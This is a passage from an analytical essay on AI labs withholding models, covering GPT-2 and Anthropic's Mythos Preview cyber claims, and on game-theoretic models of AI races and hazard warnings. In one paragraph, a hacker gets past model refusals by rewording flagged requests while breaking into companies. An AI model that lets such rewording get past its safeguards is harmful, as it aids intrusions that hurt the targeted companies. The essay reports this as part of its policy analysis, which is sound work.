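Those who defended OpenAI mostly argued that researchers needed to form good habits for future releases. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* holds that fake media had never been easier to make, and that researchers would have to get used to weighing a model's effects before releasing it. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, told MIT Technology Review that somebody had to create precedents. But Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, doubted in the same article that the work deserved such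 fanfare.

By then, researchers at Etzioni's own institute and the University of Washington had followed OpenAI's example by withholding the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs had also followed OpenAI's example. This is the best evidence that OpenAI was testing a new norm, since these groups had nothing to gain from OpenAI's publicity. It isn't conclusive, because they may have noticed how much attention a withheld model attracts.

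In March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Nobody has shown that GPT-2's fame helped to bring in the money, but fame was useful to a laboratory about to look for investors. OpenAI also kept its promises to report back after six months and to finish the staged release, even though other developers had by then published larger models. This suggests that it wanted more than the headlines, which it already had in February.

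Clark reconsidered the episode five years later, in remarks that Willison (2024) quotes. He still supported OpenAI's advice that governments should monitor AI more systematically, but warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy, because people are bad at predicting how severe the effects will be. By then he had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had also signed the GPT-2 announcement.

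### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also develop exploits, which turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic said that the model was better at both tasks than all but the most skilled people, and that the consequences could be severe once careless or hostile developers had something similar.

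Anthropic's Project Glasswing let defenders use the model first. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

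Outsiders couldn't check most of the flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so describing the rest would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published cryptographic hashes as a partial remedy. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the string, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the string and check that it matches. Anthropic promised to reveal each document once the maintainers had dealt with the flaw, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to them.

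A hash shows only that a file exists, and as Carlini and colleagues conceded, the file could be empty. But publishing hashes of empty files would have embarrassed Anthropic a few months later, so the hashes committed it to having real findings to show. For this reason, Wiblin treats them as a sign of confidence in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* The hashes covered fifteen documents at first, while Anthropic said it had found thousands of flaws.

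Other people soon made stronger claims than the company had. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described Mythos in a video that April as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line because finding a serious flaw in a system is not the same as combining enough flaws to break in. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had a model "it says is too dangerous to release to the general public", a description that left out the plan to release equivalent models with safeguards. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models.

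Security specialists were calmer. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, who called the model "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers' reaction went beyond what was known. According to the article, Anthropic's framing and its choice of a few firms had also raised the company's stature. Anthropic needed that boost because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

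Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voiced the suspicion bluntly when he spoke of "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview on 21 April, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and had reason to say this whether or not the model was dangerous, so his opinion is very weak evidence. Even if the charge is true, the warning could still be accurate, because a real danger also attracts attention.

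### Stronger evidence on attack than on discovery

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. The simulated network had no one defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

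In June the research group Epoch AI brought together all the public evidence it could find in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, into a single index. Scores on the index had been rising along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as that trend would have reached seven months later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. The 90% intervals are wide and overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is a clear jump. Some of the result depends on a benchmark that Anthropic built, but much of it comes from tests by others, including the AI Security Institute's simulations.

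Many people had meanwhile concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, and Epoch AI found good reasons for the mistake. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. In its first report, the AI Security Institute said Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, but the April version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy to distinguish between models that both scored close to the maximum, and the gap appeared only on harder ones.

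These results support the part of Anthropic's claim that mattered most to its decision. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* in May that Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting it. But the April announcement gave more prominence to the thousands of flaws, and the evidence that the model was unusually good at finding them is much weaker.

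In public records covering 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May, or 3.6 times the baseline. These records can't show whether the rise came from a better model or from more spending. A model that found 3.6 times as many flaws for the same money would produce the May figure, but so would an old model with 3.6 times the money, if the extra searching found flaws at the same rate. Spending did surge, because Anthropic was giving out credits worth up to $100 million and OpenAI had started its own programme.

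Testing other models with the same software would help separate Mythos Preview's contribution from the software's. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and AISLE sells security tools of its own. Firefox offers a better comparison. Its developer, Mozilla, made 25 security fixes in January, about 65 a month in February and March with the help of Opus 4.6, and 423 in April, when it was using Mythos Preview. Wiblin roughly estimates that the new model and the software around it each made a large difference. Mozilla rated the model as highly as an elite human researcher, but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

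The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and produced four other reports that Epoch AI counts as false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, which is reasonable because the maintainers had previously run several AI scanners on the code. But curl is also among the most heavily audited programs in the world. If it had hardly any serious flaws left, even a much better model could not have found many, so the result is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was no better than its predecessors.

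Reports from other users differ on how much human checking the model needed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, when it would normally find 5 to 10 in a month, and that about 30% of what the models flagged was wrong. Cisco wrote that a frontier model's unreviewed output was "worthless", but its security chief told Reuters that Mythos helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in discovery is probably that it reduces false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Most of these companies got free access from Anthropic and might hesitate to offend it.

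### Few repairs and an early release

In April, under 1% of the flaws found had been repaired. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the length of their own process, in which human specialists confirmed the most serious flaws before Anthropic reported them to maintainers. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said that verifying and repairing them had become the bottleneck. In June it invited about 150 more organisations to join the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

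The low figure at launch can't show how much the project later achieved. By Wiblin's numbers, Mythos Preview accounted for about 230 Firefox fixes in April alone. The launch figure is also a poor measure of the model's abilities, since a flaw is real even if a volunteer is too busy to fix it. But Anthropic had justified the restricted release as a head start for defenders. Repairs were still the bottleneck in late May, so the head start probably ended before many of them were finished.

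The withholding ended on 9 June, two months after the launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Sceptics could say that Anthropic stopped treating such a model as too dangerous to release once it had a product ready. Anthropic could answer that it had described this plan in April and then carried it out. A sincere company and a cynical one would both have released a model once they could sell it safely, so the release is weak evidence for either view.

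The danger of releasing a model depends heavily on how well its safeguards work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten requests in total, and the hacker got round each refusal by rewording the request. Uren argues that this happened because a model can't distinguish legitimate security work from crime without information about who is asking. Anthropic took a step towards checking users' identities in October, when it gave vetted security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer restrictions than the public has.

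Sceptics point out that no catastrophe has followed the release of GPT-5.5 or its rivals. Wiblin replies that the safeguards may be working, that most break-ins stay hidden for some time, and that criminals are slow to change their habits. These explanations are plausible, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence for either side. The warning about what unrestricted access would do remains the least tested of those made in April.

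### Who could check, and how fast rivals caught up

Outsiders could judge GPT-2 more easily than Mythos Preview, because anyone with the skill and enough computing power could build another GPT-2. Nobody could rebuild Mythos Preview, and only people Anthropic let in could test it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, observes that most evaluations of such models still rely on what the developer reports. In On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik argues from the model's name that a mythos is a story people accept without verifying it, and that Anthropic was asking to be believed in the same way. A name is poor evidence for such a claim, and by the time Malik wrote this in June, the British government had published test results that Anthropic did not control, though it could do so only because Anthropic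 had granted it access.

In both cases the lead was short. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 within about six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks of the announcement, and Axios reported outside tests in which a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, matched Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Wiblin had doubts about this because OpenAI was not announcing large numbers of serious new flaws, which he thought it would have done for the publicity if its model could find them. That is a fair inference, though OpenAI may not have looked for them.

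IAPS estimated in the spring that Chinese developers could reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026. Some of their models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Uren cites an independent evaluation of one, Kimi 2.5, released in January. It was competitive with closed models a month or two older on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren says such models are improving quickly, and concludes that governments should prepare for everyone having one on a desktop computer and spend less effort on keeping it from people. A rival's success complicates the charge of exaggeration, because it makes the original model look less special but also means that more people can soon do whatever damage the model makes possible.

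### What withholding costs, and who would pay it

OpenAI gave up almost nothing by withholding GPT-2 in 2019, because it had no product or customers. The decision angered other researchers, but their anger also brought publicity.

Anthropic's sacrifice looks much bigger, at $100 million in credits and two months without general sales. But the credits were valued at Anthropic's own prices, and supplying them presumably cost the company less. They also went largely to big companies that might become paying customers. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced, about five times the price of Opus 4.6 by IAPS's reckoning. Some of the outlay was therefore a reducible cost, which Anthropic could expect to recover from later sales. Reuters also reported that the model's demands for computing power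 limited who could use it, which would mean Anthropic lost less by restricting access than if it could have served everyone.

Even a large sacrifice would be hard to interpret, because a developer gives up fewer sales by withholding a mediocre model than a powerful one. In Spence's job market, by contrast, education separates applicants because it is easier for the more productive ones. Suppose a general release would earn 100 from a powerful model and 20 from an ordinary one, and the fame of having a model too dangerous to release is worth 40. Suppose too that a cautious developer counts the harm from releasing a powerful model as a loss of 80, while a careless one ignores it.

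| Developer | Gain from releasing | Gain from withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer with an ordinary model | 20 | 40 | Withholds |
| Careless developer with a powerful model | 100 | 40 | Releases |
| Cautious developer with a powerful model | 100 − 80 = 20 | 40 | Withholds |

In this example, an outsider who sees a developer withhold a model can rule out only the possibility that the developer is careless and the model is powerful. The developer may be truly cautious or may be boasting about a weak model. Boasting is less attractive when exposure is likely, so early access for independent testers and promises such as Anthropic's hashes matter more than the refusal to release the model. If the testers confirm that the model is powerful, they rule out an empty boast, and the refusal becomes good evidence of caution.

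That conclusion fails if a developer can withhold a model from the public and still sell it to selected customers. If those sales are worth 70 for a powerful model, the careless developer gains 110 by withholding it and 100 by releasing it, so it withholds the model like everyone else. An outsider then can't infer anything about the developer's caution from the refusal, even if the model is clearly powerful. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI have largely settled whether Mythos Preview was powerful. But outsiders can't tell whether a careless company in Anthropic's position would have released it, because they don't know how much income the restriction cost between April and June.

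## What models of technology races say about warnings, boasts and silence

When Anthropic announced its warning about Mythos Preview, OpenAI could infer roughly how far its competitor had got, whatever it thought of the warning. A rival that learns this may speed up, carry on as planned or give up, and a developer deciding whether to speak has to guess which. Economists and political scientists study this problem with formal models of races. The models are much simpler than the AI industry, but they help identify when news of a rival's progress makes a race safer or more dangerous.

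### When knowledge of a rival calms a race, and when it sharpens one

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race that several later papers extend. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

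Suppose two teams are racing, with μ at 1.5 and enmity at 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning has an expected value of s, the team's level of safety, so the team gains about 0.0067s. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

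If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks because they will probably lose otherwise. In this example, each team's safety level is half its capability, and the average risk rises to 50%.

If both capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between them. To overtake the leader, the follower has to accept a level of safety lower than the leader's by at least the size of the gap. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and keeps its safety at 0.2, the follower can win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. If the leader were more careful, the follower would have a reason to overtake, so the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster. Over all possible gaps, the risk averages 52%.

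| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds generally in their model. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that publish test scores with every new model now know much more about each other, so the realistic choice is between secrecy and openness, the lower two rows. Openness is slightly more dangerous than secrecy when the rivals are bitter enemies, but slightly safer when their enmity is milder.

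The highest score always wins in that model, which makes even a tiny lead worth a large risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number m, the race's decisiveness, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and more than 99% when m is 50.

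Risk generally rises with decisiveness (m), because cutting corners is pointless if it hardly affects who wins. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous above it. Close rivals who can see each other have the most to gain from a small advantage, so they become much more careful as luck begins to matter more, while states that know only that they are weak keep taking risks for longer. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer this as a reason why leading AI labs have published their results and still invested in safety, which the earlier model would not predict.

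The same reasoning implies that openness may become less safe as a technology matures, because once developers think they know what it takes to win, each has more reason to respond to a rival's news by dropping precautions. American, German and Soviet physicists published important findings on nuclear fission when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, as a bomb came to look achievable.

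Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Rival seems close | Rival seems far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are private | South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no race followed | The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the United States raced to catch up |
| Capabilities are public | The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States hurried to launch a satellite | Most states without nuclear weapons accepted a treaty against acquiring them |

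In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. American officials believed they were behind, but they responded by building missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it might have taken fewer risks if Khrushchev had proved his claim.

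That is hard to believe because the same table includes Sputnik, whose launch that October publicly demonstrated Soviet rocketry and made the United States hurry. The model fits both reactions by treating the satellite race as close and the missile race as lopsided, but the same two governments were drawing conclusions from events in the same month. The table has only one case in each of its four cells, so it can illustrate the theory but not test it.

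### A warning that also reveals progress

In these models, something outside the race determines what everybody knows, but real laboratories choose what to announce, and rivals draw conclusions from the choice. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, November 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. If the laboratory warns defenders, they will fix the problem, but a rival will also hear the warning and may speed up its own research.

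The laboratory knows three things that the rival does not: whether it has evidence of a hazard, whether its research is advanced, and what resources a warning would take to prepare, such as staff time to validate the evidence and remove details that an attacker could use. The evidence is verifiable, so the laboratory can't warn without it. A warning proves that the hazard exists but doesn't directly reveal how advanced the laboratory's research is.

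The rival can guess whether the laboratory is advanced, though, because advanced systems are more often dangerous. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects produce evidence of a hazard. Of those projects, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. Speeding up adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the laboratory is advanced, because the rival can still catch up and share the market, and adds nothing if it is not. Speeding up also subtracts 3 in either case, and another 3 if the hazard is real, because rushing makes an accident more likely and the rival would be harmed by one too.

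Without any news, the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the laboratory is advanced. Speeding up would lower the rival's payoff by 1.4 on average, so it keeps to its planned pace. Once a warning has confirmed the hazard, the harm from speeding up is 6, and speeding up is worthwhile if the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. A rival that learned of a hazard in a project picked at random would put that likelihood at 70% and would speed up, even though it had just learned that doing so was more dangerous than it had thought.

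Suppose a warning brings a laboratory a return of 4, from protection against an accident and from any outside reward. The cost of preparing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up in response, an advanced laboratory loses 3 because it has a valuable lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses 1. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often. If the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, a less advanced laboratory whose warning would cost 3 expects to lose about 0.6 to the rival, so it issues the warning for a small net gain. An advanced laboratory with the same evidence and the same cost expects to lose about 1.8, so it stays silent.

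The rival knows this, so it responds to only some warnings. If it sped up after every warning, only 8% of advanced laboratories with hazard evidence would warn, compared with 25% of the others. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, too few to justify speeding up. If the rival never responded, a third of each kind would warn, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better to speed up. Each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's only when the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. At that rate, 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of the others warn, and exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

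Ding shows that this can also happen without rivals choosing at random. If some rivals can speed up more easily than others, those with spare staff and computing power respond to a warning and the rest do not. The proportion that responds then has the same role as the 61%.

### Why a reward for warning can backfire

Governments that want more warnings might pay laboratories for them or promise legal protection. In the example, a higher reward produces more warnings, but each warning becomes more likely to make the rival speed up. When the return is 7, a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others warn, and the rival speeds up after every warning.

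Ding assumes that a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it, and that pursuit raises the chance by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce the overall risk as long as fewer than 75% of them provoke pursuit. They lower it slightly when the return is 4 and raise it when the return is 7.

| Among laboratories with hazard evidence | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
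|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 18% | 33% | 31%, a third of them confidentially |
| Other laboratories that report | 28% | 50% | 33%, all publicly |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that a public warning provokes pursuit | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk over all projects, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

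The changes in risk look tiny because most projects have no hazard to report. Ding chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

An official checking whether the reward was working would have trouble seeing the damage, because the extra pursuit would appear only in the rival's research schedule. The number of warnings would rise, all of them would be accurate, and about 60% would still come from advanced laboratories. That proportion stays steady because the rival adjusts. If the reward led too many advanced laboratories to issue warnings, a warning would become a better sign of progress, the rival would respond more often, and some advanced laboratories would fall silent again.

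In this model, voluntary warnings always lower accident risk when there is no outside reward. Preparing a warning uses resources, and issuing it may lose the laboratory part of its lead. Its only return is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it, so it wouldn't issue a warning that raised that chance. In the example, the return without a reward is only 0.75, and about 11% of warnings provoke pursuit. A moderate reward lowers risk further by prompting warnings that protect other people too. Risk is lowest when the reward brings the total return to about 2.5, and above 4.95 warnings do more harm than good.

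With a return as low as 0.75, the model also allows an outcome in which nobody warns. Each laboratory expects that a rival would certainly pursue it if it warned, and that this would harm even a less advanced laboratory more than the warning helped it. Ding considers this outcome fragile because less advanced laboratories lose least from pursuit and so have the most to gain from an unexpected warning. A rival that reasoned this way would conclude that the laboratory giving the warning was not advanced and would keep its own plans unchanged, which would make the warning safe.

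The guarantee for unrewarded warnings depends on strong assumptions. The laboratory must judge its rival's reaction correctly, and the accident it fears must be the same one that pursuit makes more likely. A company that warned mainly to protect its own customers could provoke a race that endangered everyone else. The laboratory must also gain nothing else by warning, and Ding counts publicity among the outside rewards that break the guarantee. This limits what we can conclude from the model about Mythos Preview, since the announcement raised Anthropic's stature. A company that wins investors or recruits with a warning, even a completely accurate one, may issue it even if the resulting race does more harm than the defenders can undo.

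### Reporting a hazard in confidence

If laboratories could warn only the defenders, the rival would learn nothing and have no reason to speed up. But a confidential report usually reaches fewer people who can fix the problem. Ding assumes that it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, which reduces the laboratory's return from 4 to 3.75.

When laboratories can choose between public warnings and confidential reports, the rival responds to only about 8% of public warnings. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but loses 3 if it goes public and the rival responds with pursuit. The two options are equally good for it when the chance of pursuit is 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If pursuit were more likely, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, so the rival would ignore them,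 and advanced laboratories would go back to making them. A less advanced laboratory always goes public, because its expected loss from the same chance of pursuit is only 0.08.

When the channel exists, more laboratories of both kinds report a hazard, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. Public warnings still come from advanced laboratories 60% of the time, so an observer who looked only at published warnings would again miss the improvement.

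The result depends on the channel being secure. A rival who found out about confidential reports could treat each one as a sign of progress. In the example, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the channel to avoid giving rivals that sign. Leaks are likely if the defenders include companies that also compete with the laboratory. Google and Microsoft, for instance, were partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and also develop their own AI models. A government office or an independent body might be better at keeping the reports secret, but it would have to pass the details to someone who could repair the software.

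The comparison would be less clear if there were only a confidential channel. It would prevent pursuit altogether, but public warnings could still be safer if they reached many more defenders and rarely provoked a rival. A confidential channel suits software flaws, which a few maintainers can repair, better than hazards that millions of people have to guard against, such as convincing telephone fraud.

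### When the rival doubts the warning

The rival in these examples believes in the hazard because it can verify the evidence. Real rivals may suspect exaggeration, as Sam Altman did when he spoke of fear-based marketing. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

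Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting, and then even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Selective disclosure makes this worse. A laboratory may show only its most alarming results to persuade its rival to slow down, but a rival that expects this discounts everything it is shown, including sound evidence.

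According to the paper, warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Exaggerating to a nearly level rival is risky because it can soon run the same tests. But a laboratory that issues a warning also wants to avoid being pursued, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, close competitors are also the most tempted to cut corners. An evaluator that both sides trust could confirm the hazard without revealing the laboratory's research progress.

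*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a "warning shot", an accident limited enough to survive but bad enough to alarm developers, would make them cooperate where words fail, as some people expect. In its model, coming second is worth almost nothing, so even if an accident persuades both developers that the danger is greater than they thought, each still has a strong reason not to let the other win. A developer that trusts itself to be more careful than its rival may even speed up to make sure it gets there first. On this account, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the rewards, for instance by making developers liable for damage.

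In Ding's model, by contrast, news of a hazard discourages the rival, because speeding up makes an accident more likely and the rival bears part of the loss. A warning therefore gives developers a reason to slow down if they think their own haste adds to the danger, but a reason to hurry if they think the danger comes from other people's carelessness.

### Reassuring a rival instead of impressing it

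A rival government that learned of a large American lead in AI might attack, which would be worse than speeding up its own research. Patell and Guest hope a show of restraint would avert such an attack. Their model reverses Fearon's, in which a government signals its resolve, or willingness to fight.

In the game, a government that is either restrained or aggressive first sends a signal. Its adversary sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it doesn't attack, the government gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. Suppose either type of government would lose 3 in a war, and an aggressive one would gain 10 from dominating its adversary while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would then accept sunk costs of up to 3 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one up to 13, so the adversary can't use sunk costs to tell them apart.

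Tying hands can still prevent the war if the penalty is large enough to deter even a dominant government. At a penalty of 12, an aggressive government does better by keeping its promise than by dominating. Both kinds of government make the promise, so the adversary doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Unlike a diploma that everyone has, the promise is useful even though both kinds make it, because it changes what the government will later want to do.

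Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make aggression impossible instead of just less worthwhile. For example, the United States might build AI systems that reliably refused to help it dominate other countries. An adversary would have to verify that the known systems behaved this way and that no secret ones existed, both of which would be hard at present. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the adversary is unsure whether AI could give the United States that much power, or whether the United States would abuse it, because a weaker signal might then be enough to prevent an attack.

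Companies that agree to slow down together have a similar problem with secret cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two firms that can race or keep to a slower, safer pace. A firm that cheats builds a lead until its rival finds out. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and detection takes six months, the cheat gains three months' work at full speed, and it keeps much of the benefit even if the rival then starts to race. Faster detection makes cheating less attractive, and an outside evaluator working inside each company might provide it. But joint racing is always a possible outcome in the model. If the danger is too small compared with the extra growth that racing brings, the slower pace can't last, however quickly each firm would detect cheating.

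Sharing the prize is another way to make restraint attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' race a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the two teams in the first table pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own profits, losing would matter half as much to them. With enmity at 1 and capabilities public, the risk of disaster would fall from 52% to 30%. Bova and colleagues find that firms in their model rarely want to leave such a scheme once they have joined and learned each other's capabilities, but acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that should enforce its pledge.

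### Boasts meant to discourage a rival

Economists who study patent races have mostly considered a leader that wants its rival to know about its progress. Suppose competing costs a follower 3, the prize is worth 10, and the two firms seem to be level. With a 50% chance of winning, the follower expects to gain 2 on average by staying in. If the leader discloses that it has reached an important milestone, and the follower then lowers its estimate of its own chance to 20%, the follower expects to lose 1 and drops out, leaving the leader without that competitor.

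Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, found that a leader may publish interim results, even though its rival can learn from them, because publication shows commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to leave. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if research is expensive and its rival has not revealed one. In the example above, a follower whose costs were 1 instead of 3 would stay in the race even with a 20% chance, so the leader would gain nothing by speaking.

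Patent law gives firms a separate motive to publish results. Once a result is public, any later invention has to go further beyond what is known to qualify for a patent, so disclosure makes the race longer. *Disclosure and investment as strategies in the patent race* explains that this can suit a follower who needs time to catch up, or a leader who wants to make the race too expensive for others. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a firm is ahead or behind from the fact of publication alone.

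News of a laboratory's progress can act as a boast that deters a rival or a warning that provokes pursuit, depending largely on whether the rival can still catch up. Ding assumes that it can, so the news makes speeding up more valuable. If the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would be the most eager to speak instead of the most reluctant. How a listener should interpret a laboratory's claim of great progress therefore depends on whether the laboratory thinks its rivals can catch up.

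Frontier AI has so far looked more like a race in which followers can catch up, as they soon did with GPT-2 and nearly did with Mythos Preview. AI research is expensive, as the patent models require, but a company that comes second can still sell its system, whereas the loser of a patent race may get nothing. A follower can also use a leader's boast to raise money, as Western computer scientists did when Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. Boasting is therefore unlikely to deter other large laboratories. It may work better on start-ups, which can't afford to lose an expensive race, or on investors deciding whether to fund them.

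Drug development provides some evidence on deterrence because public registers record clinical trials. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, expected news of a competitor's interim success to deter some firms and encourage others, depending on how strong the competitors were. In the trial data, disclosures deterred investment in the same field of medicine in some cases. That supports the idea that boasts can deter competitors, but drugs differ from AI models in important ways. A trial takes years, regulators check its results, and a patent can keep competitors out of the market. Competition also affects disclosure. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug affects whether firms disclose their own trial results.

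### What the models leave out, and how to test them

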